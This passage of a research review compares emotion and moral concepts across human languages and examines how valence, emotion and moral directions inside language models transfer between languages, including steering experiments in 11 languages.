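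Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999), in *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, replied that such reports are impressions, and that ethnographers who look for differences will find them. Russell had also said that the reports needed to be confirmed by other methods. The reply's strongest evidence is an experiment by Romney, Moore and Rusch, in which Americans and Japanese judged the similarity of 15 emotion terms. The two groups shared 66 per cent of the structure in these judgements, and only 6 per cent was specific to one culture. Differences between individuals accounted for 9 per cent and measurement error for 19 per cent.

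Hupka and colleagues also point out that millions of people learn foreign languages and communicate successfully, and that people can explain an emotion word that has no equivalent. Wierzbicka could accept both points. If explaining "grust'" in English takes a paragraph, English speakers can understand the word, but "sadness" is still not an exact translation.

One study used dictionaries to look for 25 categories of English emotion words in other languages. The researchers assumed that the most widespread categories were the oldest, and concluded that most languages had named emotions in a similar order, beginning with anger and guilt. They counted a language as having a category if it had an equivalent for just one of the category's English words, which makes the categories look more universal than the words are. Because the search started from English, it also couldn't find categories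 that English lacks.

Wierzbicka instead defines emotion words using a small set of simple concepts, including "feel", "good" and "bad", that are supposed to have exact equivalents in every language. So although she is a prominent critic of the idea that sadness is universal, she still accepts a universal contrast between feeling good and feeling bad.

### English and Korean speakers

More recent work compares how emotions relate to one another, which does not require each translation to be exact. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025) asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotions (1,596 pairs in all) on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings for each pair had a rank correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, so English and Korean speakers largely agreed on which pairs were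 more alike. The ratings do not measure how pleasant people found each emotion or how often they felt it.

Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, and Kwon and colleagues describe the remaining 48 per cent as unshared variance, which they take as a sign of language-specific patterns. Some of this variance must be noise, since each average is based on only about 16 English or 14 Korean ratings. Romney and colleagues estimated measurement error separately, which is one reason their culture-specific share was so much smaller.

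In both English and Korean, pleasant and unpleasant emotions formed separate clusters, and many of the differences between the languages were within those clusters. English speakers considered guilt and shame more alike than Korean speakers did. Unhappiness was close to despair and hopelessness for English speakers, but close to anger and exasperation for Korean speakers. Korean speakers also gave moderate similarity ratings to unlikely pairs, such as boredom and horror or happiness and regret. That may reflect a different understanding of these emotions or a tendency to avoid the bottom of the scale.

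The comparison probably understates the differences, because the researchers drew up the list in English and then translated it, which left out emotions that only Korean has a word for. Even for the emotions on the list, 25 translators working independently agreed on average only 66.5 per cent of the time, and four bilingual experts had to settle the final versions.

Kwon and colleagues gave the same task to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The table shows how strongly the models' ratings correlated with those of each group of people.

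| Model | Language of the prompt | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 | English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A model that copied the English speakers' ratings exactly would have a correlation of 0.72 with the Korean ratings. Prompting in Korean raised the models' correlation only slightly above that. The correlation of 0.93 also indicates that the English averages are fairly reliable, since noisy averages could hardly correlate so highly with anything. There is no similar evidence that the Korean averages are reliable.

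### Posts and headlines in 15 African languages

European and East Asian languages dominate this kind of research. *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025) analysed existing datasets of social media posts and news headlines with emotion labels. It studied the emotions expressed in whole texts, not the meanings of emotion words.

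Unpleasant emotions often appeared together: anger and disgust in 4,953 texts, and sadness and fear in 2,889. Joy rarely appeared with an unpleasant emotion. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the link between fear and sadness crosses cultural boundaries. But they combined the counts from all 15 languages, so a few languages with many labelled texts could produce the pattern even if others did not follow it.

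The balance of positive and negative texts varied widely between languages, though the choice of texts probably explains much of the variation. In Nigerian Pidgin, 55.3 per cent of the texts were negative. Zulu and Xhosa are closely related and their texts came from the same source, yet 66.2 per cent of the Xhosa texts were positive, compared with 15.3 per cent of the Zulu texts. Emakhuwa and Mozambican Portuguese, which are unrelated, had identical shares of positive and negative texts.

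Even sorting emotions into positive and negative is open to question. Ahmad and colleagues counted surprise as positive, but in their data it appeared with sadness 2,380 times and with joy only 1,214 times. A valence score for these texts therefore depends partly on counting surprise as positive, which the data do not support.

### The feelings people want

People who agree about which feelings are pleasant may still want different ones. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes actual affect, the feelings people have, from ideal affect, the feelings they want to have. Two people might both rate calm and excitement at 8 out of 10 for pleasantness, but one hopes for a calm weekend and the other for an exciting one. Tsai and colleagues found that Americans of European descent wanted excited states more, and calm ones less, than Chinese people in Hong Kong did.

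However, a preference for calm or excitement does not fully describe how a culture values emotions. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* compared people in Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In both places, people gave better evaluations to emotions they saw as more positive, more arousing or more socially engaging. When the evaluations concerned what society values, positivity mattered more to the Dutch participants, while arousal and social engagement mattered more to those in Hong Kong. If people in Hong Kong simply preferred calm, we would not expect them to evaluate more arousing emotions better. But valuing an emotion is not quite the same as wanting to feel it, and the researchers did not measure cultural traits that might explain the difference between the two places.

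### What a measuring scale can assume

The main evidence against a shared valence scale comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which compared the feelings that English and Japanese speakers reported. After adjustment for variation within each culture, the correlations for many specific feelings, including fear, sadness and amusement, were above 0.9. The correlation was 0.74 for valence and −0.07 for arousal. The paper's interpretation is that valence and arousal are judgements people form based on the specific feelings, and that these judgements are more culture-specific.

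The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey concerns people's reactions and the word networks concern vocabulary. Two people can agree that a horror film is frightening but disagree about whether the fright is enjoyable. They would then match on fear and differ on valence, even if both their languages group the word for fear with other unpleasant emotions.

Pleasantness is still the safest starting point for a scale meant to work in many languages. It organised the vocabulary of most language families and the judgements of both English and Korean speakers. Even in the survey where it did worse than specific feelings, its correlation was a substantial 0.74. Arousal is riskier because, although it predicted word clusters well, English and Japanese speakers' reports of it did not match at all.

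Speakers of each language would still need to place their own words on the scale, because a word that means both pity and love can end up at either end depending on how it is translated. A scale for a particular emotion needs more checking. For instance, an English questionnaire that treats guilt and shame as nearly interchangeable may combine answers that Korean speakers would keep apart. Finding out which feelings people value requires a separate question about what they would like to feel, since a high pleasantness score for a feeling doesn't show that people want to feel it.

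## Directions for good and bad feeling inside models

Human languages group their emotion words mainly by pleasantness, so a model's valence direction is a natural candidate for transfer between languages. Models have such a direction in English, and it usually works in other languages too. Published estimates of how closely different languages' directions match range from almost unrelated to almost identical, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

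### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m(e) is the average for one emotion and m is the average over all of them, the vector for that emotion is

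v(e) = m(e) − m

Each emotion vector was a difference in means, the model's average activity for that emotion minus its average across all the emotions. The directions in which the model's activity varied most on emotionally neutral text were then removed from these vectors.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user still said they felt great.

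Sofroniew and colleagues analysed the 171 vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and resembled arousal. For the 45 words that also had ratings from a study of people, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with pleasantness and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. They do not find this surprising, since even simple numerical representations of the words might show the same pattern. Almost three quarters of the variation lies outside the first component, so a valence direction leaves out most of what distinguishes one emotion vector from another.

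The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. They then repeated the comparisons with an emotion vector added to the tokens that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had originally chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift correlated at 0.85 with how well the same vector had predicted the model's original preferences.

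The emotion words, activities and human ratings in these experiments were all in English, but there is one small sign that the vectors extend to other languages. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to the "surprised" vector, four of the five tokens it promoted most were English words or fragments such as "shock" and "stun". The other was the Chinese character 震, which means "shake" and is part of the usual word for "shocked". A direction derived from English stories can evidently promote a fitting Chinese word, but one character is little evidence of how the model would handle Chinese text.

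### High cosines and modest accuracy

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested decoding transfer more broadly in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, using emotion-labelled texts in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Hindi. For each emotion, they compared the average activation on these human-written texts with the average on a synthetic reference dataset, in which a model had rewritten neutral sentences to express different emotions. In five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.84 to 0.94 for English texts and 0.83 to 0.94 for the others.

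A linear classifier working in the space built from the synthetic data did much worse, identifying the emotion of human-written texts 39 to 47 per cent of the time in English and 40 to 45 per cent in the other languages. The steering experiments cover nine emotions, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

Cosines can be high while accuracy is modest, because the cosine depends only on the average texts and not on how widely individual texts scatter around them. Suppose the average joyful and sad texts lie 1 unit apart along some line, and texts of each kind scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2. If the averages were in the same places in English and Hindi, the cosine would be 1, but a threshold halfway between the joyful and sad averages would classify only about 60 per cent of texts correctly.

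The cosines may also be high for a reason unrelated to emotion. Every text moves the residual stream a long way in some common direction, because every text is a text. If the researchers did not subtract that common part, it counts towards the similarity. Suppose the common part has length 10 and joy adds 2 in a second dimension in the synthetic texts but subtracts 2 in the Hindi ones:

| | Synthetic texts | Hindi texts |
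|---|---|---|
| Average for joy | (10, 2) | (10, −2) |
| Common part | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| What joy adds | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |

The cosine between the two averages is (100 − 4) / 104 = 0.92, well inside the range that Reichman and colleagues report, even though joy's contributions to the two averages point in opposite directions (cosine −1). Reichman and colleagues centred the activations when they built their emotional space, but they do not describe doing so for the cosines. Comparing joy in one dataset with sadness in the other would show how much of the similarity is common to all emotions.

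The accuracy figures are more informative, especially for single datasets. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training to follow instructions.

| Texts | Language | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | English | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Tweets (CARER) | English | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| News headlines | English | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Tweets (EmoEvent) | English | 0.55 | 0.11 |
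| Tweets (EmoEvent) | Spanish | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Short stories | Hindi | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Plays from the 18th and 19th centuries | German | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| YouTube and Facebook comments | Italian | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Texts for children | French | 0.39 | 0.60 |

EmoEvent allows the fairest comparison because it is the only dataset that covers two languages. In the base model, accuracy on its Spanish half was only 5 points lower than on its English half. In the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on both halves fell to 0.11, which is chance level. The same happened in three other models. Because the failure affected English and Spanish equally and did not affect the other datasets, it looks more like a problem with EmoEvent's labels than an effect of language. Without EmoEvent, the non-English average would be about 0.53 in all four of these models, and the English average would be between 0.48 and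 0.58.

A classifier detects emotion in Hindi, French and Italian about as well as in English. The differences between kinds of text are larger than any clear difference between languages, and German may have scored poorly in the base model because the German texts are old plays. Some datasets also contain far more of one emotion than another, so always guessing the most common emotion in them would beat 11 per cent.

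Reichman and colleagues also checked whether distances between texts matched those in the synthetic data, using school mathematics problems as a control that should fit badly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, distances between the mathematics problems were stretched by an average factor of 29. The factor was close to 1 for four of the nine emotional datasets and about 0.5 for the English headlines. For the other four, the paper gives no average because 40 to 71 per cent of the layers were highly distorted. On another measure, the mathematics problems fitted slightly better than the English headlines. The evidence for a shared geometry therefore depends on the dataset and the measure.

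The researchers then trained a small network for each emotion to shift the model's activity so that it would name that emotion when asked about a text. In Llama, the share of answers naming the chosen emotion rose from 9 to 83 per cent for English texts and from 8 to 84 per cent for texts in other languages. The method worked less well in Hindi, where the final rate was 67 per cent in Llama and 46 per cent in Ministral. The network calculates a different shift for each text, which makes it more powerful than a fixed direction. The test also counts an answer of "envy" as a success when the text expresses no envy. In one example of rewriting, steering towards fear turned the French for "I knew that I was taking risks" into "I fear that I was taking risks", replacing one verb and leaving the French ungrammatical.

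### An axis from nine stories

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found far lower cosines between languages. They wrote nine very short stories, each conveying a different emotion or a neutral state. The disgust story, for example, involves mouldy leftovers, and the joy story an unexpected letter of acceptance. They had a model write 50 paraphrases of each story, then averaged the second-to-last layer's activity at the last token of each story's paraphrases. They used the first principal component of the nine averages as their valence axis. In Qwen3-4B, a positive English film review scored higher on this axis than a negative one 83 per cent of the time.

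When they repeated this in other languages, the cosine similarity was 0.47 between the English and Spanish axes, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and only 0.16 between English and French. A similarity of 0.16 is well above chance, because the cosines of random vectors in a space the size of Qwen3-4B's have a standard deviation of about 0.02. But it is a weak match for two languages with so much training text.

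Noise alone does not easily explain the pattern. Suppose that all three axes were noisy estimates of one shared direction, with cosines of a, b and c to that direction for English, Spanish and French. If the noise were independent, the cosines between languages would be the products ab, bc and ac. The reported values would then require

b² = (ab × bc) / ac = (0.47 × 0.46) / 0.16 = 1.35

which is impossible, because no cosine can exceed 1. The Spanish axis must share something with English that French lacks, or the reverse. A likely reason is that nine stories differ in many ways besides valence. The first component might be mostly pleasantness in English and partly arousal, or some feature of the plots, in French.

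Radwan and colleagues also translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and tested the resulting axes on English film reviews. In Qwen3-4B, performance fell to chance. In mT0-base, a much smaller model designed for many languages, all three axes did better than the English one. Radwan and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen3-4B to a bias towards English. Another possible explanation is that they took the axes from the second-to-last layer. A model's late layers turn shared concepts into words of the output language, so the same stories might give a better axis in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B.

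A low cosine also doesn't prove that the model has a separate representation of feeling for each language. Radwan and colleagues removed their axis from Qwen3-4B's activity and trained a new classifier on what remained. The score on the film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. Sentiment is evidently readable along many directions, so two languages could yield different ones even if the model represented feeling the same way in both.

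The method failed for arousal on text, even in English. An axis built from nine stories of high and low arousal performed close to chance on every text benchmark. Claude's emotion vectors did have a component resembling arousal, so a model may represent arousal even if nine stories are too few to find it.

### Directions from word lists

The cosines are much higher when researchers use thousands of words instead of nine stories. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) used English words that people had rated for valence from 0 to 1, and automatic translations that kept the English ratings. They treated words above 0.8 as positive and words below 0.2 as negative. They fed each word to the model without context, averaged the activity over its tokens, and took the difference between the positive and negative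 means at every layer.

They compared a direction that used only the English words with one that pooled the words of 11 languages. Four were high-resource (English, German, Chinese and Japanese), four mid-resource (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian and Basque) and three low-resource (Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese). The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction training.

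The results of the three studies look contradictory when set side by side.

| Study | Vectors | Languages | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichman and colleagues | Average activity for each emotion | Five languages with synthetic texts | 0.83–0.94 |
| Radwan and colleagues | Main axis of nine story averages | English with Spanish; English with French | 0.47; 0.16 |
| Laurent and colleagues | Positive words minus negative words | English with Javanese | 0.91–0.98 |

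The subtraction in the last row cancels whatever positive and negative words have in common, so a shared average can't account for those high values. But a few dimensions may dominate them. Laurent and colleagues steered with only a small set of dimensions that a classifier found useful for separating positive from negative words. In Gemma, the full vector reached a length of more than 10,000, and the selected part only about 500. Squared lengths add up across dimensions, so at those peak values the selected part would make up about (500 / 10,000)² = 0.25 per cent of the total. If the cosines cover the full vectors, as they appear to, they barely reflect the part used for steering. The cosine could be above 0.99 even if the selected parts in two languages were completely unrelated.

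The large values may not reflect sentiment. In many language models, the first token of a text produces enormous values in a few dimensions. If that happened here, averaging over a word's tokens would preserve these values for a one-token word but reduce them to a third for a three-token word. A difference in the number of tokens between the positive and negative words would then become part of the "sentiment" direction. The vectors in Llama reach their full length in the first layer and hardly change until near the end, which would fit this explanation. Choosing a small set of dimensions before steering may have removed much of this effect.

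### Steering sentiment in 11 languages

Steering gives a more direct test. Laurent and colleagues used a model to help write 1,000 neutral English prompts, such as a sentence about someone turning on a computer, and to translate them into the other ten languages. The models being tested continued each prompt twice, once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment, and another program identified the language. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. The table shows success rates in per cent for the English direction and the pooled direction.

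| Language | Gemma, English | Gemma, pooled | Qwen, English | Qwen, pooled | Llama, English | Llama, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 44.5 | 45.1 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 86.2 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 34.3 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 80.2 | 76.8 | 23.9 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
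| Icelandic | 62.3 | 66.8 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Estonian | 78.0 | 77.8 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 37.9 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Some continuations would be positive or negative without any steering, so these rates need a baseline. If an unsteered model wrote positive text with probability p and negative text with probability n, its success rate over the two targets would be (p + n) / 2. This cannot exceed 50 per cent, because p and n add up to at most 1, so any higher rate must come from steering. Gemma exceeds 50 per cent in nine of the 11 languages, including Hausa and Basque, while Llama does so only in English and German, and Qwen only in Chinese.

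A lower success rate can still reflect some steering. Charts of the continuations show shifts towards the intended sentiment in Qwen and Llama as well, though neutral text remained the most common result in Qwen's mid- and low-resource languages. Laurent and colleagues also tested whether their selected dimensions mattered by replacing them with random ones in the same layers. For Gemma in Hausa, the success rate fell from 56 to 16 per cent. For Qwen in Javanese, it fell from 9 to 6 per cent, which chance could explain, but the share of continuations with the intended sentiment fell clearly, from 27 to 12 per cent.

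The two halves of the success criterion fail for different reasons. The following results use the pooled direction.

| Model and language | Right sentiment (%) | Right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Hausa | 64.4 | 90.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemma, Javanese | 62.7 | 64.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma, Sundanese | 63.7 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, Icelandic | 12.4 | 94.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen, Hausa | 4.9 | 60.9 | 2.1 |
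| Llama, Javanese | 31.2 | 33.5 | 4.2 |

In Gemma, the direction produced the intended sentiment about equally often in Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. The success rates differ because Gemma often stopped writing in Javanese or Sundanese. Llama also switched languages. About 31 of every 100 of its continuations of Javanese prompts had the right sentiment, but only 4 of those 31 were in Javanese. Qwen kept writing in Icelandic, but usually without the intended sentiment. Only this kind of failure suggests that the direction itself has little effect. The models might also switch languages without steering, and Laurent and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

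The figures for Javanese are also less certain than those for English. A native speaker checked 150 of GPT-4.1's judgements and agreed with 78 per cent, whereas agreement in English was about 97 per cent. Of the 50 Javanese texts GPT-4.1 had called positive, the speaker considered 7 negative and 7 neutral.

### Why long vectors break the output

Steering a model too strongly makes it write nonsense, which Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. They tried strengths of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in five languages and found that the English direction often caused collapse at the higher settings, especially in Qwen and Llama. At full strength, it made Llama continue a Javanese prompt by repeating "Not. I." and made Qwen produce strings of meaningless syllables. The pooled direction was usually more stable, though it also caused collapse in Gemma at full strength.

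Their explanation is that vectors from high-resource languages are too long for low-resource ones. In Gemma, the pooled direction was about 5,000 long, while the direction from Javanese words alone was about 2,000. If the two are nearly parallel, adding the pooled direction at full strength moves a Javanese text about 2.5 times the distance between the average negative and the average positive Javanese word. Adding it at half strength moves the text about 1.25 times that distance. The relative difference is larger in the other models. Javanese vectors stayed below 200 in Qwen and below 5 in Llama, while Chinese vectors, the longest in both, peaked at about 1,150 and 24.

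The push also accumulates, because in most of the best settings for the pooled direction, the researchers added it at every layer. A vector that is slightly too long at one layer can therefore add up, by the last layer, to activity far from anything the model produces on ordinary text.

Laurent and colleagues infer that low-resource languages occupy a more compact region of the model's space, but the length of a difference in means measures the gap between two averages, not how widely texts scatter. Javanese texts could be as spread out as English ones, with positive and negative words simply closer together on average. Bad translations would also shrink the gap. If translation errors replaced 30 per cent of the words in each group with words from the other, the vector would keep only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40 per cent of its length, the same as the ratio of 2,000 to 5,000. Whether a push causes collapse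 probably depends on its size relative to the normal variation within the language, and measuring that variation would test the explanation directly.

Whatever the reason for the short vectors, the steering strength should depend on the target language. An English direction that breaks Javanese output at full strength may work at a lower one, so using a single strength can make transfer look worse than it is. Laurent and colleagues chose one strength for each model and type of direction, and their description suggests they used all the languages together to choose it. A separate strength for each language might have improved the results in Javanese and Sundanese.

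### Why pooling languages helps

Pooling has a small benefit. In the mid-resource languages, it raised the average success rate by 2.5 percentage points in Gemma and Qwen and by 1.4 in Llama, all statistically significant increases. In the low-resource languages, only Gemma improved significantly, by 2 points. Qwen's rate barely changed and Llama's fell slightly, so the conclusion that pooling works better for low-resource languages holds for only one of the three models. In the high-resource languages, pooling slightly lowered the average in every model, and the drop in Gemma was significant.

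An average can help by being shorter or by pointing closer to the target language's own direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the English vector was (2, 0) and language B's vector was (0.8, 0.6), so their average is (1.4, 0.3).

| | English vector | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 1.43 |
| Cosine similarity to B's own vector | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Movement along B's axis | 1.6 | 1.3 |
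| Sideways movement | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Averaging cuts the ratio of sideways to intended movement from 0.75 to 0.46, which lowering the steering strength alone could not do. If the sideways movement pushes a model out of the target language, averaging should also help the model keep writing in that language.

To separate length from direction, Laurent and colleagues ran a further experiment with Gemma in Hausa.

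| Direction | Layers and dimensions chosen for | Right sentiment (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original length | English | 60.8 | 54.6 |
| English, rescaled to the pooled length | English | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| English, rescaled to the pooled length | Pooled | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 64.4 | 58.9 |

Pooling raised the success rate by 4.3 points. Correcting the length accounts for 1.5 of those points, the choice of layers and dimensions for 0.4, and the direction itself for the remaining 2.4. The pooled direction was significantly better than both rescaled ones at producing the right sentiment, but the differences in success rate could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only one language in one model, chosen because pooling had worked well there.

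The pooled direction may work better in Hausa because it combines many languages or because the pool includes Hausa words. Leaving Hausa out of the pool would distinguish these explanations, but Laurent and colleagues tested only languages that were in it. In the work on figurative language, averages that excluded the target language often did as well as that language's own direction, so the improvement may well come from combining languages.

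They also did not test a direction derived only from a language's own words, except in English. This matters for their most striking exception, Qwen in Chinese, where the direction from English words succeeded 53.4 per cent of the time and the pooled direction only 48.0. They attribute the drop to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, since pooling with other languages would dilute its distinctive Chinese representations. But if Chinese sentiment had its own direction in Qwen, a pool that includes Chinese should have done better than English alone. A simpler possibility is that the English direction is stronger and Qwen is good enough at Chinese to work under it.

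### A vector for naming emotions

A model can also have a direction for the task of recognising feelings, separate from any direction for the feelings themselves. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied such a direction in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*. They used function vectors, which capture what a model learns from worked examples in its prompt.

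To build one, they first found the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that matter most for following examples. Using a simple task unrelated to emotion labelling, they gave the model examples with shuffled labels, which confuse it, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correctly labelled examples. They selected the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer. They then showed the model prompts with five examples of emotion labelling, averaged each selected head's output across these prompts, and summed the averages into a vector that they could add to the residual stream when the prompt contained no examples.

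The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B on sentences that people had labelled with any of six emotions. The score is macro-F1, which combines the share of true labels the model predicts with the share of its predictions that are correct. It is averaged over the emotions, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Language of the test | No vector | English vector | Vector from the test language | Range over all five vectors |
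|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.8 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 70.7–74.5 |

Adding a vector raised the score by at least 14 points in every case, and the vector's source language made little difference. The English vector raised the score more than the German vector did in German and the Chinese vector did in Chinese, though by little more than the variation between repeated runs. This is some of the clearest evidence that emotion-related steering transfers across languages, at least among those with plenty of training text.

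The transferred effect may have more to do with the form of the answer than with feeling. Xue and colleagues scored only the model's first token, so a model that understood the sentence but began its answer with a word other than the label would get no credit. In a second experiment, they added distracting labels, such as colours and countries, to the list of options. Without a vector, the score for Chinese was 0. If the model had only misjudged the emotions, it would have got a few right by luck, so it must have been answering with something other than emotion words. A vector raised the score to as much as 42.7, apparently by making the model choose emotion words again.

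The vector averages over examples of many emotions, so it doesn't favor joy over sadness. It can make a model label the feelings expressed in a Chinese sentence, but the model still has to infer them from the sentence. A shared vector for this task would therefore be just as useful if Chinese and English speakers disagreed about which sentences were sad.

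## Moral words and moral directions

A moral direction has to order actions from wrong to right. A direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant is not enough, because some bad things, such as a toothache, aren't morally wrong. For one moral direction to mean the same thing in several languages, their speakers would have to agree on which bad things are moral failings.

Psychologists disagree about how widely people share moral judgements. Researchers have found directions in language models that match human moral ratings in five languages, but did not steer with them. Steering with other directions changes a model's answers to moral questionnaires, but researchers have tested this only within one language.

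### "Immoral" in English and Chinese

The standard Chinese translation of "immoral" is "bu daode". In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel and colleagues compared the behaviour that Chinese and Western participants described with these words. Western participants linked immorality closely to harm. Chinese participants were more likely to apply "bu daode" to uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, than to exceptionally harmful behaviour. Chinese also has a word for "uncivilised", "bu wenming", and Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius examined both terms in 2018.

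The finding concerns which acts people apply a word to. Chinese speakers need not consider spitting worse than murder; they may think of murder as a crime first. This matters for contrast sets because a researcher could build what they call the Chinese direction for immorality from either of two lists. An English list of immoral acts, translated into Chinese, would mostly contain harmful acts, so its direction would separate harmful from harmless. A list collected from Chinese speakers under the heading "bu daode" would contain more littering and queue-jumping, so its direction would partly encode manners.

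Plainer words such as "good" and "bad" may translate better. If Wierzbicka is right that every language has exact equivalents of these two, speakers of any language can call an act bad, even if their language has no word that distinguishes moral failings from rudeness.

There is also evidence that people in different societies approve of much the same things. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. The judgement was positive in 961 of 962 cases. This is strong evidence against the idea that societies routinely condemn what others consider virtuous. It is weaker evidence about how they judge conflicts between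 virtues, such as loyalty to a brother and respect for someone else's property. The search also covered only these seven kinds of cooperation, so it could not find moral rules about anything else.

### Moral foundations theory

Most research on morality in language models relies on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere have the same few innate moral concerns (five in the original version), but cultures and individuals weigh them differently.

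| Foundation | Concern |
|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable people from harm |
| Fairness | Cooperating honestly and dealing with cheats |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group |
| Authority | Respecting hierarchy and social order |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Avoiding contamination, in a religious as well as a physical sense |

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures these weights with 30 questions, such as how relevant someone's emotional suffering is to a moral judgement. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, summarises the main objections to it: the five-part structure did not appear consistently in different societies, the questions suited people in rich Western countries best, and a single fairness score mixed two beliefs about who should get what.

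Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire in 2023, after studies in 25 populations. It has 36 new questions and replaces fairness with two foundations. Equality is the belief that everyone should have the same resources and opportunities, while proportionality is the belief that people should get what their contribution earns. If three people share a bonus and one of them did most of the work, equality means equal shares, while proportionality means that person gets more. A "fairness" direction computed from examples of both would therefore average two beliefs that can conflict. Atari and colleagues also tested for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions relate to the underlying concerns in the same way in each population. Without it, a country might score higher on loyalty only because people there read the questions differently.

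Some critics reject the claim that the theory's foundations are innate or call the choice of foundations contrived. A rival account holds that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. The Chinese use of "bu daode" does not fit this account well, because people applied the word to acts that do little harm.

### A direction from wrong to right

Schramowski and colleagues described an early moral direction in a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper on language models' human-like biases about right and wrong. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. It puts verbs with clearly good or bad connotations into ten questions each, such as "Should I [verb]?". A sentence-embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the ten vectors for each verb are averaged. The first principal component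 of these averages is the moral direction. Because only the verb changes between sets of questions, the largest difference should be the value judgement. After rescaling, the verbs lie between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good), and any new sentence is scored by its position along the same direction.

Unlike a difference in means, this calculation does not use labels for the good and bad verbs. The researchers' own values affect the result through their choice of verbs. The method can only analyze existing text, because sentence-embedding models do not generate any.

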